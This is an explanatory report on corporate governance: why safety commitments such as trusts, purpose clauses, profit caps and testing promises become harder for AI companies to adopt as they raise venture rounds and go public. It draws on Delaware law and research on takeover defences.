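# Which safety commitments get harder for AI companies to adopt as they grow

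## What is a safety commitment, and what changes as an AI company grows?

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of the filing required to sell shares to the public. The announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (OpenAI, 2026), set no date for the sale and said it might be a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". OpenAI did not name them, and they may have had nothing to do with safety. Three months later, though, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a sale in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him defending the company's "incredibly complicated structure", in which a nonprofit controls a for-profit business. Altman argued that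 OpenAI needed this structure to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

Both remarks fit a wider claim that some ways of putting safety first are open to an AI company only while it is young, small or private. A safety commitment here is a structure, rule or promise intended to make a company put safety ahead of profit or speed in some situations. These commitments range from elaborate legal arrangements, such as a trust that picks directors, to a paragraph in a blog post. Whether a company can still adopt them as it grows depends a good deal on who owns it and who sits on its board.

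### The parts of a company

Shareholders own a company. Its charter (the certificate of incorporation) sets out its purpose and the rights of each class of share, and overrides its other internal documents. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest spending and initiates the biggest decisions, such as issuing new shares or selling the company. The executives run the company day to day.

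Common stock, the ordinary kind of share, usually carries a vote, and its holders are paid last if the company is sold or closes. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, usually buy preferred stock instead. A glossary by SEC staff (2024) lists the rights of preferred stockholders as repayment ahead of common holders, protection against later share issues, dividends, and limited voting rights, such as electing a named director or approving major transactions. Investors often add a protective provision, a clause that lets them veto listed actions, such as changing the charter.

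A veto gives investors less power than a majority of the board. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) explains that investors with a protective provision can block a sale they dislike, but they need directors to start one.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a PBC must declare its status and list its purpose in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both PBCs. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange and the company counts as listed.

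### From founding to listing

When a company starts, its founders own the common stock and make all the decisions. It may not have a working board. Ewens and Malenko found startups whose boards were still empty when they first raised venture capital.

Seed money comes next, from friends, family, wealthy individuals or small funds. They often invest through a convertible note, which is a loan that later turns into shares, or a "simple agreement for future equity", which is a promise of shares once a specified event occurs. These backers own no stock until the conversion, so they don't dilute the founders' votes. At this stage, a founder who wants an unusual clause in the charter needs approval from very few people.

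That changes with the priced rounds (Series A, Series B and so on). Investors and the company agree on what the company is worth, and the investors buy preferred stock at that price. If the company is worth $1 million and an investor adds $250,000, it is then worth $1.25 million, and the investor owns 20% while the founders keep 80%. Each further round shrinks the founders' share again. If the company sells 20% of itself in each of four rounds, the founders keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, before counting any shares for employees.

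Control of the board also shifts from founders and executives to investors as startups raise money. Ewens and Malenko traced the boards of 7,780 American startups between 2002 and 2017. After the first venture round, the median board had two founders or executives and one investor. After the second, it had two of each, plus an independent director who could break ties. Founders and executives controlled 48% of boards at the first round and investors controlled 20%, but by the fourth round investors controlled 62%. Founders' shrinking stakes explain part of this shift, but it persisted when Ewens and Malenko accounted for ownership.

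Investors do not always take control of a startup's board as it raises money. Among companies that raised their first venture money in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round. For companies that first raised in 2013, the figure was about 25%. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change to founders' bargaining power, since more money was chasing startups and founders could negotiate better terms. Their data end before the current AI boom, but founders in high demand among investors presumably give up less control than these averages suggest.

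Investors negotiate their rights by contract in each funding round, and the next round can change them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a cloud-security startup in which two venture funds held preferred stock and one board seat each. When the company ran into trouble and needed new investors, the board approved a plan to attract them by converting the existing preferred stock into common stock, which ended the funds' right to be repaid first. The larger fund's stake fell from 32% to 14%, and the new investors took 60% of the votes and control of the board. An early board seat doesn't guarantee much influence either. At FairX, a futures exchange, a fund with about 15% of the shares had one of the three directors. That director opposed selling the company to Coinbase, but the two founders outvoted him.

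Some companies then stay private while growing very large, and their new money may come from other technology firms rather than venture funds. According to Nolan (2026), Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion provided immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones. Amazon held a mixture of preferred stock and convertible notes, while Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion. Anthropic's valuation by then was $965 billion. Such large investors do not necessarily have voting power in proportion to their stakes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

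Anthropic reached the last stage in November 2026, when it sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). A company that once needed only a few founders to agree now has many shareholders, and who they are changes every trading day.

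OpenAI is still private. In an interview in AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", but that once a company joins them "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you".

### Six kinds of commitment

Control by outsiders means that people with no financial stake in the company have power over its board. A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit parent controls OpenAI's board.

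Special voting shares give some holders more votes than their investment would earn them. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share, which pays them nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Such a share protects safety only as far as its holders care about safety, since they can use the votes for anything.

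A purpose clause is the part of a company's charter that states its mission. Anthropic's commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term, which leaves its directors broad discretion.

A limit on profit caps what investors can earn. For example, they might receive up to a hundred times what they put in, with anything above that going to a charity. The cap is meant to reduce the incentive to pursue very large gains when caution would cost the most.

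Reserved resources are money, staff or computing power that the company sets aside for safety work. The best-known form is a compute reservation, in which the company promises a stated share or amount of computing power.

Promises about testing and release cover which tests a company runs on a model, what results would lead it to withhold the model, and who else may examine the model. A company can make these promises after it has grown large. In September 2026, when Anthropic was already among the most valuable companies in the world, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company.

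The table shows the usual arrangement once a company has outside investors. Contracts vary, and an investor may have negotiated a say in almost any decision.

| Commitment | Where the company writes it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Control by outsiders | Charter, and the papers of the trust or nonprofit | The board, the shareholders (including investors with a veto) and the outsiders themselves |
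| Special voting shares | Charter | The board and the shareholders, within the exchange's rules if the company is listed |
| Purpose clause | Charter | The board and the shareholders |
| Limit on profit | Charter or investment contracts | The board and the investors whose gains it limits |
| Reserved resources | Budget, internal policy or public pledge | The executives, and the board for large sums |
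| Testing and release | Internal policy, public pledge or a contract with a tester | The executives, often the board, and any outside tester |

When a company is founded, the same two or three people fill almost all the roles in the right-hand column. Later, those roles are divided among more people. But a company can reserve computing power or promise a test without a shareholder vote, so having more shareholders does not by itself make either commitment harder.

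### What "harder" means

People who say that a commitment gets harder with growth may have quite different obstacles in mind.

Sometimes a company can't adopt a commitment because a rule forbids it. Stock exchanges restrict what a listed company may do to the voting power of shares that already trade, while private companies face no such restriction. This kind of obstacle begins on a particular date, which need not have much to do with the company's size. Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it arranged to issue the founders' Class F share, and it scheduled the issue for immediately before its IPO closed.

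As an AI company grows, a commitment more often becomes harder to adopt because more people must consent to it than because a rule prevents it. A company that has raised four priced rounds may have four groups of preferred holders, some with vetoes, and any of them might see a new trust or a profit cap as a threat to what they paid for. Unlike a rule, consent can be negotiated. Investors may accept a clause they dislike in exchange for a lower share price, or because they badly want to own part of the company.

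A commitment can also cost more as a company grows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Setting aside one per cent of that would cost $8 billion, compared with $100,000 for a startup with a $10 million computing bill. The larger sum isn't obviously harder to find, because Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. A better measure is what the company gives up, such as the products it could have run on those chips or its position against a rival that reserves nothing. Delay can be measured the same way. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic agreed in the run-up to its listing to take in the outside evaluators on its own, but it will slow its development of new models, which would mean giving up more, only if the rest of the industry slows too.

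Adopting a commitment is also different from keeping it, and commitments that are easier to adopt can be easier to drop. Executives who can announce a testing policy without anyone's approval can usually withdraw it the same way, whereas a charter clause that took many signatures to add will generally take many to remove. Even then, there may be a way around it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

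A commitment can also fail without any change to its wording. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board still had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive when it fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and only one director from before the firing kept a seat.

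## Do new investors make a commitment harder to adopt?

New investors often make a commitment harder to adopt, because each new group may get its own veto. The added difficulty depends on how the company's lawyers draft those vetoes and how many other investors are competing for the shares.

### How a company changes its charter

Venture-backed American companies generally incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law determines who must approve a new charter clause. Before a company has received any payment for its shares, section 241 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a majority of the directors amend the charter without a shareholder vote. This period usually ends soon after incorporation, when the founders buy their shares, but they still need only their own approval while they are the only shareholders.

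After the first payment, section 242 applies. The board must pass a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, so shareholders cannot start the process. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it in a separate vote. If it would harm only one series within the class, such as the Series A preferred stock, that series holds the separate vote instead of the whole class. Finally, the company files a certificate with the state. A revision of section 242 that took effect on 1 August 2026 left these steps unchanged.

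The separate class vote protects investors less than they might expect. Fox Corporation has voting Class B shares and Class A shares with almost no voting rights. In 2022 its board proposed a charter amendment to shield officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Class A holders would lose the ability to sue for those damages, but the Delaware courts held that the ability to sue was not a power, preference or special right of their shares, so they got no separate vote. By the same reasoning, a clause committing an AI company to a safety mission probably wouldn't trigger a class vote, even if it made the preferred stock less valuable. A cap on profits would trigger one, because it changes how much the shares can pay.

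Section 242 also lets founders protect a clause once it is in the charter. If the charter requires, say, an 80% vote to remove the clause, only an 80% vote can change that requirement.

### The vetoes that investors add

Investors rarely rely on the class vote alone. Most start from standard contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) describes these contracts as a baseline that companies at every stage use and then negotiate heavily. They include a model charter and a separate investors' rights agreement.

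Protective provisions normally go in the charter. A typical one bars the company from amending any part of its charter or bylaws unless the holders of most Series B shares consent, and any amendment made without their consent is void. The company would need their consent to add a safety mission, even one that would not otherwise trigger a class vote, because adding a mission amends the charter whether or not it affects anyone's special rights.

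The wording of a veto matters. Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007) describes two Delaware disputes, from 2002 and 2004, in which the charter clearly required the objecting investors' consent to change their terms, but the companies changed the terms through a merger instead of an ordinary amendment. Investors' lawyers now commonly write the veto to cover mergers as well.

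Some investors also want a veto for the director they appoint. According to Startup Company Lawyer, this veto usually goes in the investors' rights agreement or another contract, partly because California officials would reject a charter that gave one director more power than the rest. It can cover decisions that shareholders never vote on, including spending, so an early investor might be able to block a compute reservation.

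The model charter affects the timing of a commitment too. A company can give its board standing authority to create new series of preferred stock, but the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* calls this unusual for a venture-backed company and leaves it out. Without that authority, the company has to amend its charter every time it sells a new series. Founders can therefore put a safety clause in the same amendment as the new investment, and existing investors who want the money have a reason to accept both. Founders who adopt the form without editing it start with no mission in their charter, because its purpose clause covers any lawful business.

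### Counting the consents

Suppose three founders make up their company's board and want its charter to bar the company from releasing an AI model until an outside tester has examined it. If they act before anyone has paid for shares, they need only a majority vote of the board.

In the first round, a venture fund buys 20% of the company and gets one of three board seats and a veto over charter changes. The same clause now needs approval from the board, the shareholders and the fund. The founders can still win the board vote two to one and the shareholder vote with their 80%, so only the fund could block the clause.

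After two more rounds of the same size, the founders hold about 51% of the shares, before counting shares for employees, so they can still narrowly win a shareholder vote. The board has two founders, two investors and an independent director, so the founders need the independent director's support to outvote the investors. Each of the three series of preferred stock may also have its own veto.

Just before listing, the company has sold seven series of shares and the founders own 15% of it. They can no longer win a board vote or a shareholder vote on their own.

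| Stage | Founders' stake | Approvals if each series has a veto | Approvals if all preferred holders share one veto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before anyone pays for shares | All | 1 | 1 |
| After the first round | 80% | 3 | 3 |
| After the third round | 51% | 5 | 3 |
| Just before listing | 15% | 9 | 3 |
| Just after listing | 14% | 2 | 2 |

If investors share a single veto, the number of approvals a commitment needs stays at three from the first round until the listing, and investors who bought most of the preferred stock can outvote a small early fund that objects. Persuading a majority of the investors from seven rounds still takes more work than persuading one fund.

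The fall at the end comes from a standard term in venture contracts. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) found that 95% of the venture financing rounds they studied required investors' preferred stock to convert automatically into common stock under certain conditions, almost always a sufficiently successful IPO. The median required IPO price was three times what the investors had paid. Conversion ends the investors' special vetoes. The company then needs approval only from its board and the holders of a majority of its outstanding shares, but thousands of funds and individuals may own those shares, and many won't vote.

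A profit cap would be harder to add than the testing clause at every stage after the first round. Even if the investors gave up their contractual vetoes, the preferred holders would still get a separate class vote under section 242.

### How much control investors really get

The founders in this example do better than most founders did in the 1990s. Kaplan and Stromberg read the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture firms, nearly all of them from the 1990s. They recorded whether founders or investors were guaranteed a majority of the votes under each contract, however well or badly the company later did. Founders had that guarantee after only 8% of second rounds, 3% of third rounds and none of the later rounds. Investors had it after 61% of second rounds and 71% of fourth or later rounds.

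Investors gained control of boards more slowly. They had a guaranteed board majority after 27% of second rounds and 55% of fourth or later rounds. In many of the other companies, outside directors chosen jointly by founders and investors held the deciding votes. A founder proposing a safety clause at one of these companies would have to persuade a director whose job was to settle disputes between the two sides.

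These contracts came from venture firms that already knew the researchers, and they predate the more founder-friendly terms of the 2010s. But in the larger and newer sample that Ewens and Malenko studied, investors who controlled a board in one year had an 89% chance of controlling it the next, which suggests that lost control is hard to recover.

Founders can ask investors to give up rights, and some investors agree. In about 30% of the later rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, the parties renegotiated some term from an earlier round. Most often they changed the IPO price that would trigger conversion or the amount investors would receive if the company closed or changed hands. None of the common changes resembled adopting a new mission or adding an outside director.

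The parties to newer contracts are similarly reluctant to make large changes. *Changing the Nexus* (Bengtsson and Sensoy, 2009) compared 227 contracts at 210 startups with the contracts from the preceding rounds on six terms affecting how investors are paid. More than half of the new contracts copied all six. Earlier investors forfeited shares or converted them to common stock in only 6% of cases, though their terms changed in smaller ways about half the time. The law allowed any of these changes only if those earlier investors agreed.

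Bengtsson and Sensoy had no comparable data on votes or board seats. If those terms are equally persistent, which is plausible but unproven, the next contract would tend to follow the first in including or omitting a safety clause.

*Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) also offers some evidence of what investors pay for consent, based on the sales of 50 Silicon Valley companies in 2003 and 2004. The investors often wanted to sell, while founders and employees could obstruct a sale that would leave them with little. In 39 of the sales, the investors received everything they were due under their contracts. In the other 11, they gave up an average of $3.7 million, or about 11% of what they were due, to the common shareholders. The expected concession was about $1.5 million larger where investors lacked a board majority, other things being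 equal.

In those sales, the investors needed consent. A founder who wants to add a safety clause late needs consent from the investors instead, and may have to offer them something in return, such as cheaper shares in the next round. The modest sums are encouraging, but unlike a promise to delay a product, a sale gives everyone some cash to divide.

### Who pays for a late commitment

Share prices are a second reason to make a commitment early. Investors can offer less for shares if they know about a costly commitment before they buy. If the company makes the commitment later, they will already have paid the higher price.

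Suppose a company would be worth $10 million after an investor puts in $2 million, and the testing clause would reduce that value by 1%, or $100,000. Without the clause, the investor gets 20% of the company. If the founders have already put the clause in the charter, the company is worth $9.9 million, so the investor asks for 20.2% to get $2 million worth of shares. The founders' stake is then worth $7.9 million instead of $8 million, which means they bear the whole $100,000 loss.

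Now suppose the founders add the clause the day after the investment. The investor's 20% falls in value to $1.98 million. The founders bear $80,000 of the cost and have shifted the other $20,000 to the investor.

If the same company is worth $380 billion just before listing, a 1% loss comes to $3.8 billion. The founders, who own 15%, would lose $570 million, and everyone else would lose $3.23 billion. The loss is still 1%, so an investor with $1,000 in shares loses $10 in either case. But 85% of the loss now falls on people who bought or earned their shares when there was no clause, and many of them can vote against it. If the clause had been there from the beginning, they would have known about it when deciding what the shares were worth.

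The total does matter in one respect. Hardly anyone would hire lawyers over $20,000, while several large funds might do so over $3.23 billion.

This argument assumes that investors can put a price on the clause, which is doubtful at the start. A valuation of $10 million for a company with no product is largely guesswork, and few seed investors could tell whether a testing rule had lowered it by 1%. An investor who dislikes the rule may simply decline to invest. Price and terms are also evidently not perfect substitutes, since Bengtsson and Sensoy found that when a company's value had fallen, new investors often demanded better contract terms even though they could have asked for a lower share price.

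Later investors may also have expected the company to add safety commitments to those already in its charter. Someone who buys into a company with a published safety mission can guess that its directors might one day delay a product, and may pay less for shares as a result. A new clause also need not lower the company's value. If the clause requires outside testing, and that testing prevents a serious accident or reassures large customers, shareholders who bought before it was added could gain.

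### When investors compete to get in

Growth can either weaken or strengthen a company's bargaining position with new investors. Ewens and Malenko point out that a larger startup needs more money and may have to give up control to get it, but its higher value may let it satisfy investors with shares alone. A company that many investors want to fund may find it easier to get their consent to a commitment at a very high valuation than a struggling startup does at a low one.

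Two of their tests measure how much founders' bargaining power matters. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, startups in some industries no longer had to buy their own servers, so they needed less money from investors. In those industries, the chance that founders controlled the board after the first funding round rose by about 7 percentage points relative to other industries, from a base of 36%, and the chance of investor control fell by about the same amount. The other test found that founders were 13 percentage points less likely to control the board where investors' bargaining power was greatest than where it was moderate.

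Some companies developing the largest AI models have avoided giving up more control, despite needing far more money than in the cloud example, because investors are competing to fund them. According to the law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*, private funds worldwide had $4.63 trillion uninvested in mid-2025, and many were competing to invest in a small number of AI companies. Founders of those companies have won board majorities and shares with ten votes each, and some can veto later funding rounds. They have also narrowed investors' vetoes, for example by letting investors block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

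Goodwin does not say how many deals include such terms, and it says they are confined to a narrow part of the market. Elsewhere, broad investor vetoes are still standard. But the firm's account fits the earlier evidence on bargaining power.

A founder with one hesitant seed investor may lose the company by insisting on the testing clause, even though the clause would cost only $100,000. Years later, five funds might compete to buy $1 billion of the company's stock. The clause makes that stock worth $10 million less to them, but a fund that objects can lose its place to one of the other four. The company can also make the clause a condition of the whole round. Existing investors with vetoes could then block the clause only by turning down money that might raise the value of their own shares. They might still do it, but the clause looks easier to obtain than it did at the seed stage.

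A founder who already has several offers at the first round is in an even better position, because there are no earlier investors to persuade. Goodwin reports that founders of the most sought-after AI companies now have the most leverage at the first institutional round or even before it, rather than at the IPO. So although a boom gives companies that started with little leverage another chance to adopt a commitment, it also gives the strongest companies even more reason to adopt one early.

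Founders do not necessarily use this leverage for safety. The terms Goodwin lists give founders control and chances to sell some of their own shares, and none concerns how a company tests or releases its models. Control can make a safety clause much easier to adopt later, since a founder who holds most of the votes and faces few investor vetoes needs little permission. But Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture investors have been giving founders more equity and control and abandoning their old role as monitors, while startups have been taking unprecedented risks.

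The founders' advantage may not last either. Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, at a $10 billion valuation, and one of its co-founders then left for Meta. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* suggested that investors might respond by asking for protection against key people leaving, or by making founders wait longer to earn their shares. If investors insist on tougher terms, founders who put off a safety clause during the boom may have to give up something else to get it.

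## Do companies keep the governance they start with?

A safety clause that founders win during a boom must still survive later boards, later investors and perhaps a stock market listing. AI companies are too few and too young to show how long such clauses usually last. Economists have much better records for takeover defences, which are charter or bylaw rules that make it harder for outsiders to buy a company or replace its board. Like safety clauses, they restrict what future owners can do with the company.

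Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021), in *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, followed 2,283 American companies that listed between 1997 and 2011. They used each company's charter, bylaws, prospectus and later filings up to 2014 to count how many of six common takeover defences it had each year. They left out companies with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes. Other researchers have studied those companies by age separately.

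| Defence | What it does | Who has to agree to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Puts only some directors up for election each year, so a buyer needs more than one election to win the board | The board and the shareholders |
| Supermajority for mergers | Requires more than a simple majority of votes to approve a merger | The board and the shareholders |
| Supermajority for charter changes | Requires more than a simple majority of votes to amend the charter | The board and the shareholders |
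| Limit on bylaw changes | Restricts shareholders' power to amend the bylaws | The board |
| Poison pill | Lets other shareholders buy cheap new shares if a bidder acquires too many, which dilutes the bidder | The board |
| Golden parachute | Pays executives a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover | The board |

Golden parachutes, the last of these, may not belong on the list. According to Karpoff and Wittry's *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (2023), most evidence suggests that they make takeovers easier, presumably because executives who expect a payment resist less. Johnson and his co-authors got similar results when they left golden parachutes out.

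### What companies adopt when they list

The companies had an average of 2.4 of the six defences when they listed, and 92% had at least one. They acquired most of their defences at the IPO, by which time a venture-backed company has usually been through several funding rounds. So companies can still add strong charter terms after their early years. An IPO is a good opportunity to add them, because investors' special vetoes normally end then.

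Researchers disagree about why companies adopt these defences. *Takeover Defenses of IPO Firms* (Field and Karpoff, 2002) found them more often at companies whose managers had high pay, few shares and weak supervision from other shareholders. Companies with a defence were less likely to be bought later, but those that were bought did not fetch a higher premium. Field and Karpoff concluded that managers were protecting themselves at other shareholders' expense.

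This complicates the argument that founders pay for a clause they adopt before investors buy in. A manager who owns 2% of a company at its IPO bears very little of the cost of a bad clause, so the people who set the terms at an IPO may have less reason to choose well than those who set them at founding.

*The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, offers a more favourable explanation. Suppose a manufacturer designs its products around a young supplier's chip. If a rival buys the supplier and stops making the chip, the manufacturer has to redesign its products. A takeover defence makes that less likely, so the supplier's promise to keep making the chip is more believable. Johnson and his co-authors found that newly listed companies had more defences when they had important business relationships to protect, and that those relationships lasted longer when the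 companies had more defences.

Of the reasons for adopting a defence, this one is the most like the reason for adopting a safety commitment. In both cases a company limits what its future owners can do so that outsiders will trust it today. But the manufacturer can refuse to buy the chip until it gets the protection it wants. Someone harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with the company that built it, so the company has less commercial reason to reassure that person.

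Takeover defences may also let better management teams build long-run value after an IPO, as Chemmanur, Paeglis and Simonyan argue in work described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018).

Companies may sometimes choose their takeover defences without much thought. Johnson and his co-authors cite Coates (2001) and Daines and Klausner (2001) as evidence that a company's defences depend partly on which law firm it hired, where it was based and what other companies were doing when it listed, none of which has much to do with its own business. If lawyers' habits can spread staggered boards, they could also spread safety clauses, and habit may be part of the reason most charters lack such clauses.

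### How rarely companies change their defences

After listing, companies changed none of the six defences in 94.0% of the years that Johnson and colleagues observed. They added at least one in 4.7% of years and removed at least one in 1.3%. Most companies (93.3%) never removed a defence.

That last figure slightly overstates how permanent the defences are. The average company spent only about six years in the sample after its IPO, since buyers acquired 45% of the companies and another 26% left the exchange for other reasons. If the chance of removing a defence stayed at 1.3% a year, about 88% of companies would keep all their defences for ten years and 77% for twenty.

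In the yearly counts, however, the chance of a company removing defences rose from about 0.5% a year in the first seven years after the IPO to about 4.5% a year between the tenth and the fourteenth. Some of this increase may be due to outside events rather than the companies' age. Companies in the sample began to reach their tenth year in 2007, and from 2011 to 2014 Harvard Law School's Shareholder Rights Project campaigned against staggered boards. The project says it encouraged 121 companies to drop them.

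Company size also seems to affect whether governance terms last. Karpoff and Wittry report that staggered boards have become less common among large companies since 2000, while small companies have adopted more of them. The Harvard project also tended to target large companies. A growing company may therefore face more pressure to change its old charter terms, even though it must persuade more shareholders to do so.

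Companies added takeover defences more than three times as often as they removed them. Most of the additions were poison pills and golden parachutes, which a board can adopt without asking shareholders. A board could presumably add a safety policy in the same way, even late in the company's growth.

These figures cover only six provisions, and companies amend their charters for many other reasons, such as creating more shares. The figures also start at the IPO. Before then, a company may rewrite its charter at every funding round, so a clause adopted at founding has to last through a much less settled period than the one the figures cover.

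### Why old defences cost shareholders more

Johnson and his co-authors measured what defences were worth to shareholders using Tobin's q, which is the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A company whose assets are valued at $250 million by investors and $100 million in its accounts has a q of 2.5. A high q generally means that investors expect the company to earn more from its assets than their accounting value implies.

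At the IPO, q exceeded the industry median by an average of 2.52 for companies with many defences and 2.09 for companies with few. Among companies that had been listed for ten years or more, those with many defences had the lower q, exceeding the median by an average of 0.36, compared with 1.25 for those with few.

The pattern remained after adjusting for size, industry, ownership and other differences. Each additional defence was associated with a q 0.283 higher at the IPO but 0.173 lower after ten years or more. For an average company, that is a gain of $23.0 million at first and a loss of $41.5 million later. The relationship turned negative about four or five years after listing, though the estimates for those years are too close to zero to be reliable.

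Johnson and his co-authors attribute the reversal to changes in the companies. Young companies got more value from sales to a few large customers and from founders who still ran the business, so their defences had more relationships to protect. Older companies appeared to waste more money, and their defences had come to protect complacent managers. Investors valued an extra dollar of cash at about $1.03 in a company one to five years past its IPO, but at only 75 cents after ten years, perhaps because they expected managers to spend some of it badly.

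Companies choose their own defences, so it is hard to be sure that the defences caused any of this. A company with excellent prospects might adopt many defences and then decline for unrelated reasons. To check whether companies leaving the sample explained the pattern, Johnson and his co-authors followed the 544 that survived for at least ten years, and found the same reversal. Most of the defences had also been in place for years before values fell, so the fall can't have prompted companies to adopt them.

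They also tried to isolate differences in defences that had causes outside the company. Using the habits of each company's law firm, they estimated a reversal about twice as large as their ordinary estimate. Using the choices of nearby companies and others that listed around the same time, they estimated a reversal about sixty times as large, which is too big to take literally. They accept that they can't completely rule out other explanations. The evidence for the direction of the change is good, but its size is much less certain.

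Removing a defence takes work even when it has become costly, because one shareholder may have to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone, while the managers oppose it. Companies were more likely to remove defences when the benefits of keeping them were low and when someone had already organised the shareholders. The usual yearly chance of removal was about 1%. According to Johnson and his co-authors, being a target of the Harvard project raised it by about 1.1 percentage points, and having an activist hedge fund as an investor raised it by about 0.4 points. Removal was less likely where it needed a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval.

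### Would a safety clause last as long?

A safety clause might be easier to remove than a takeover defence, because managers would often favour removing it. Takeover defences protect managers' jobs, and only the board can propose a charter amendment, so shareholders who want to end a staggered board need the cooperation of directors who may benefit from it.

Suppose instead that the charter contains the outside-testing clause from the earlier example, and the chief executive thinks it is slowing the company down. The executive can ask the board to propose removing the clause, and the company can pay to campaign for the change. Shareholders who want to keep the clause now have to organise against management. Their one advantage is that not voting counts as voting no. The 1.3% removal rate comes from provisions that managers generally wanted to keep, so the rate would probably be higher for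 provisions they wanted to drop.

A safety rule in the charter may be less protected than the history of takeover defences suggests, unless founders back it with something stronger, such as an 80% vote requirement or an outsider's veto.

The fall in share value also doesn't capture every effect of the testing rule. Investors may value the company less if the rule delays a profitable model, but if it prevents an accident, many of the people it saves may own no shares, so the benefit to them won't appear in Tobin's q. The number of takeover defences would be an even worse measure of a company's safety than of its governance. Karpoff and Wittry reject it even as a measure of governance quality, since the same defence can help shareholders at one company and hurt them at another.

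A commitment's effect on share value helps predict whether shareholders will want to remove it. A new AI company might gain customers from a rule requiring outside testing because it has no record for them to judge. Ten years later, it may have a trusted brand and customers who would stay without the rule. Shareholders would then be paying for a rule that no longer brings in much business, even if the company's models had become more dangerous and the public had more reason to want it.

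A charter that is hard to change also preserves mistakes. Founders might require every model to pass a particular test for offensive language, and later find that the main danger is a model that can break into computer networks. Staff would still have to run the old test, even though it wouldn't detect the new danger. If the charter instead required testing but let an independent body choose the tests, they could be updated more easily, though the company would depend on that body's judgement.

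Many leading AI companies also differ from those in the sample in that their founders keep special voting rights. Even within the sample, Johnson and his co-authors found that takeover defences mattered less where insiders already controlled the votes. At a company run by such founders, what happens to a safety clause depends more on what the founders want than on persuading scattered shareholders.

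### When founders' ideas about the company change

Founders decide some things that never appear in a charter, such as whom to hire, why people should stay and how closely to supervise them. In the 1990s, researchers began studying these choices at young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, used the resulting records to examine what happened when a company abandoned its founder's ideas.

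The full study covered 173 companies, typically about six years old when the interviewers first visited. The interviewers asked a founder of each company whether there had been "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. Two researchers separately classified the answers by how the company expected to keep people (loyalty, interesting work or pay), what it chose them for (immediate skills, long-term potential or cultural fit), and how it controlled their work (colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures or direct supervision).

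Most founders' answers resembled one of five combinations, though about 30% fitted none of them. The most common combination, at 34% of companies, was an "engineering" model, in which people with the right skills did interesting work and colleagues kept one another in line. A "commitment" model relied on loyalty and cultural fit, while a "bureaucracy" model used formal procedures.

Baron and his co-authors compared the founder's answers with the chief executive's at each company. The two matched on all three points at 44% of the companies with usable data. The figure was 57% where a founder still ran the company and 23% where someone else had taken over. These informal arrangements therefore changed far more often than the takeover defences, and companies could change them without filing an amendment or winning a shareholder vote.

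Companies that changed their model had higher staff turnover. The 101 companies that supplied staff records lost an average of 13% of their employees a year. Baron and his co-authors analysed the square root of this rate to limit the influence of extreme cases, and reported that turnover was 3.92 percentage points higher after a change on all three points. That figure is too low, because they squared the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each one before subtracting. Their equation predicts a square root of 2.594 for a company that kept its model and 4.574 for one that changed it completely. Squaring each number gives turnover of about 7% and 21% a year, a gap of 14 points.

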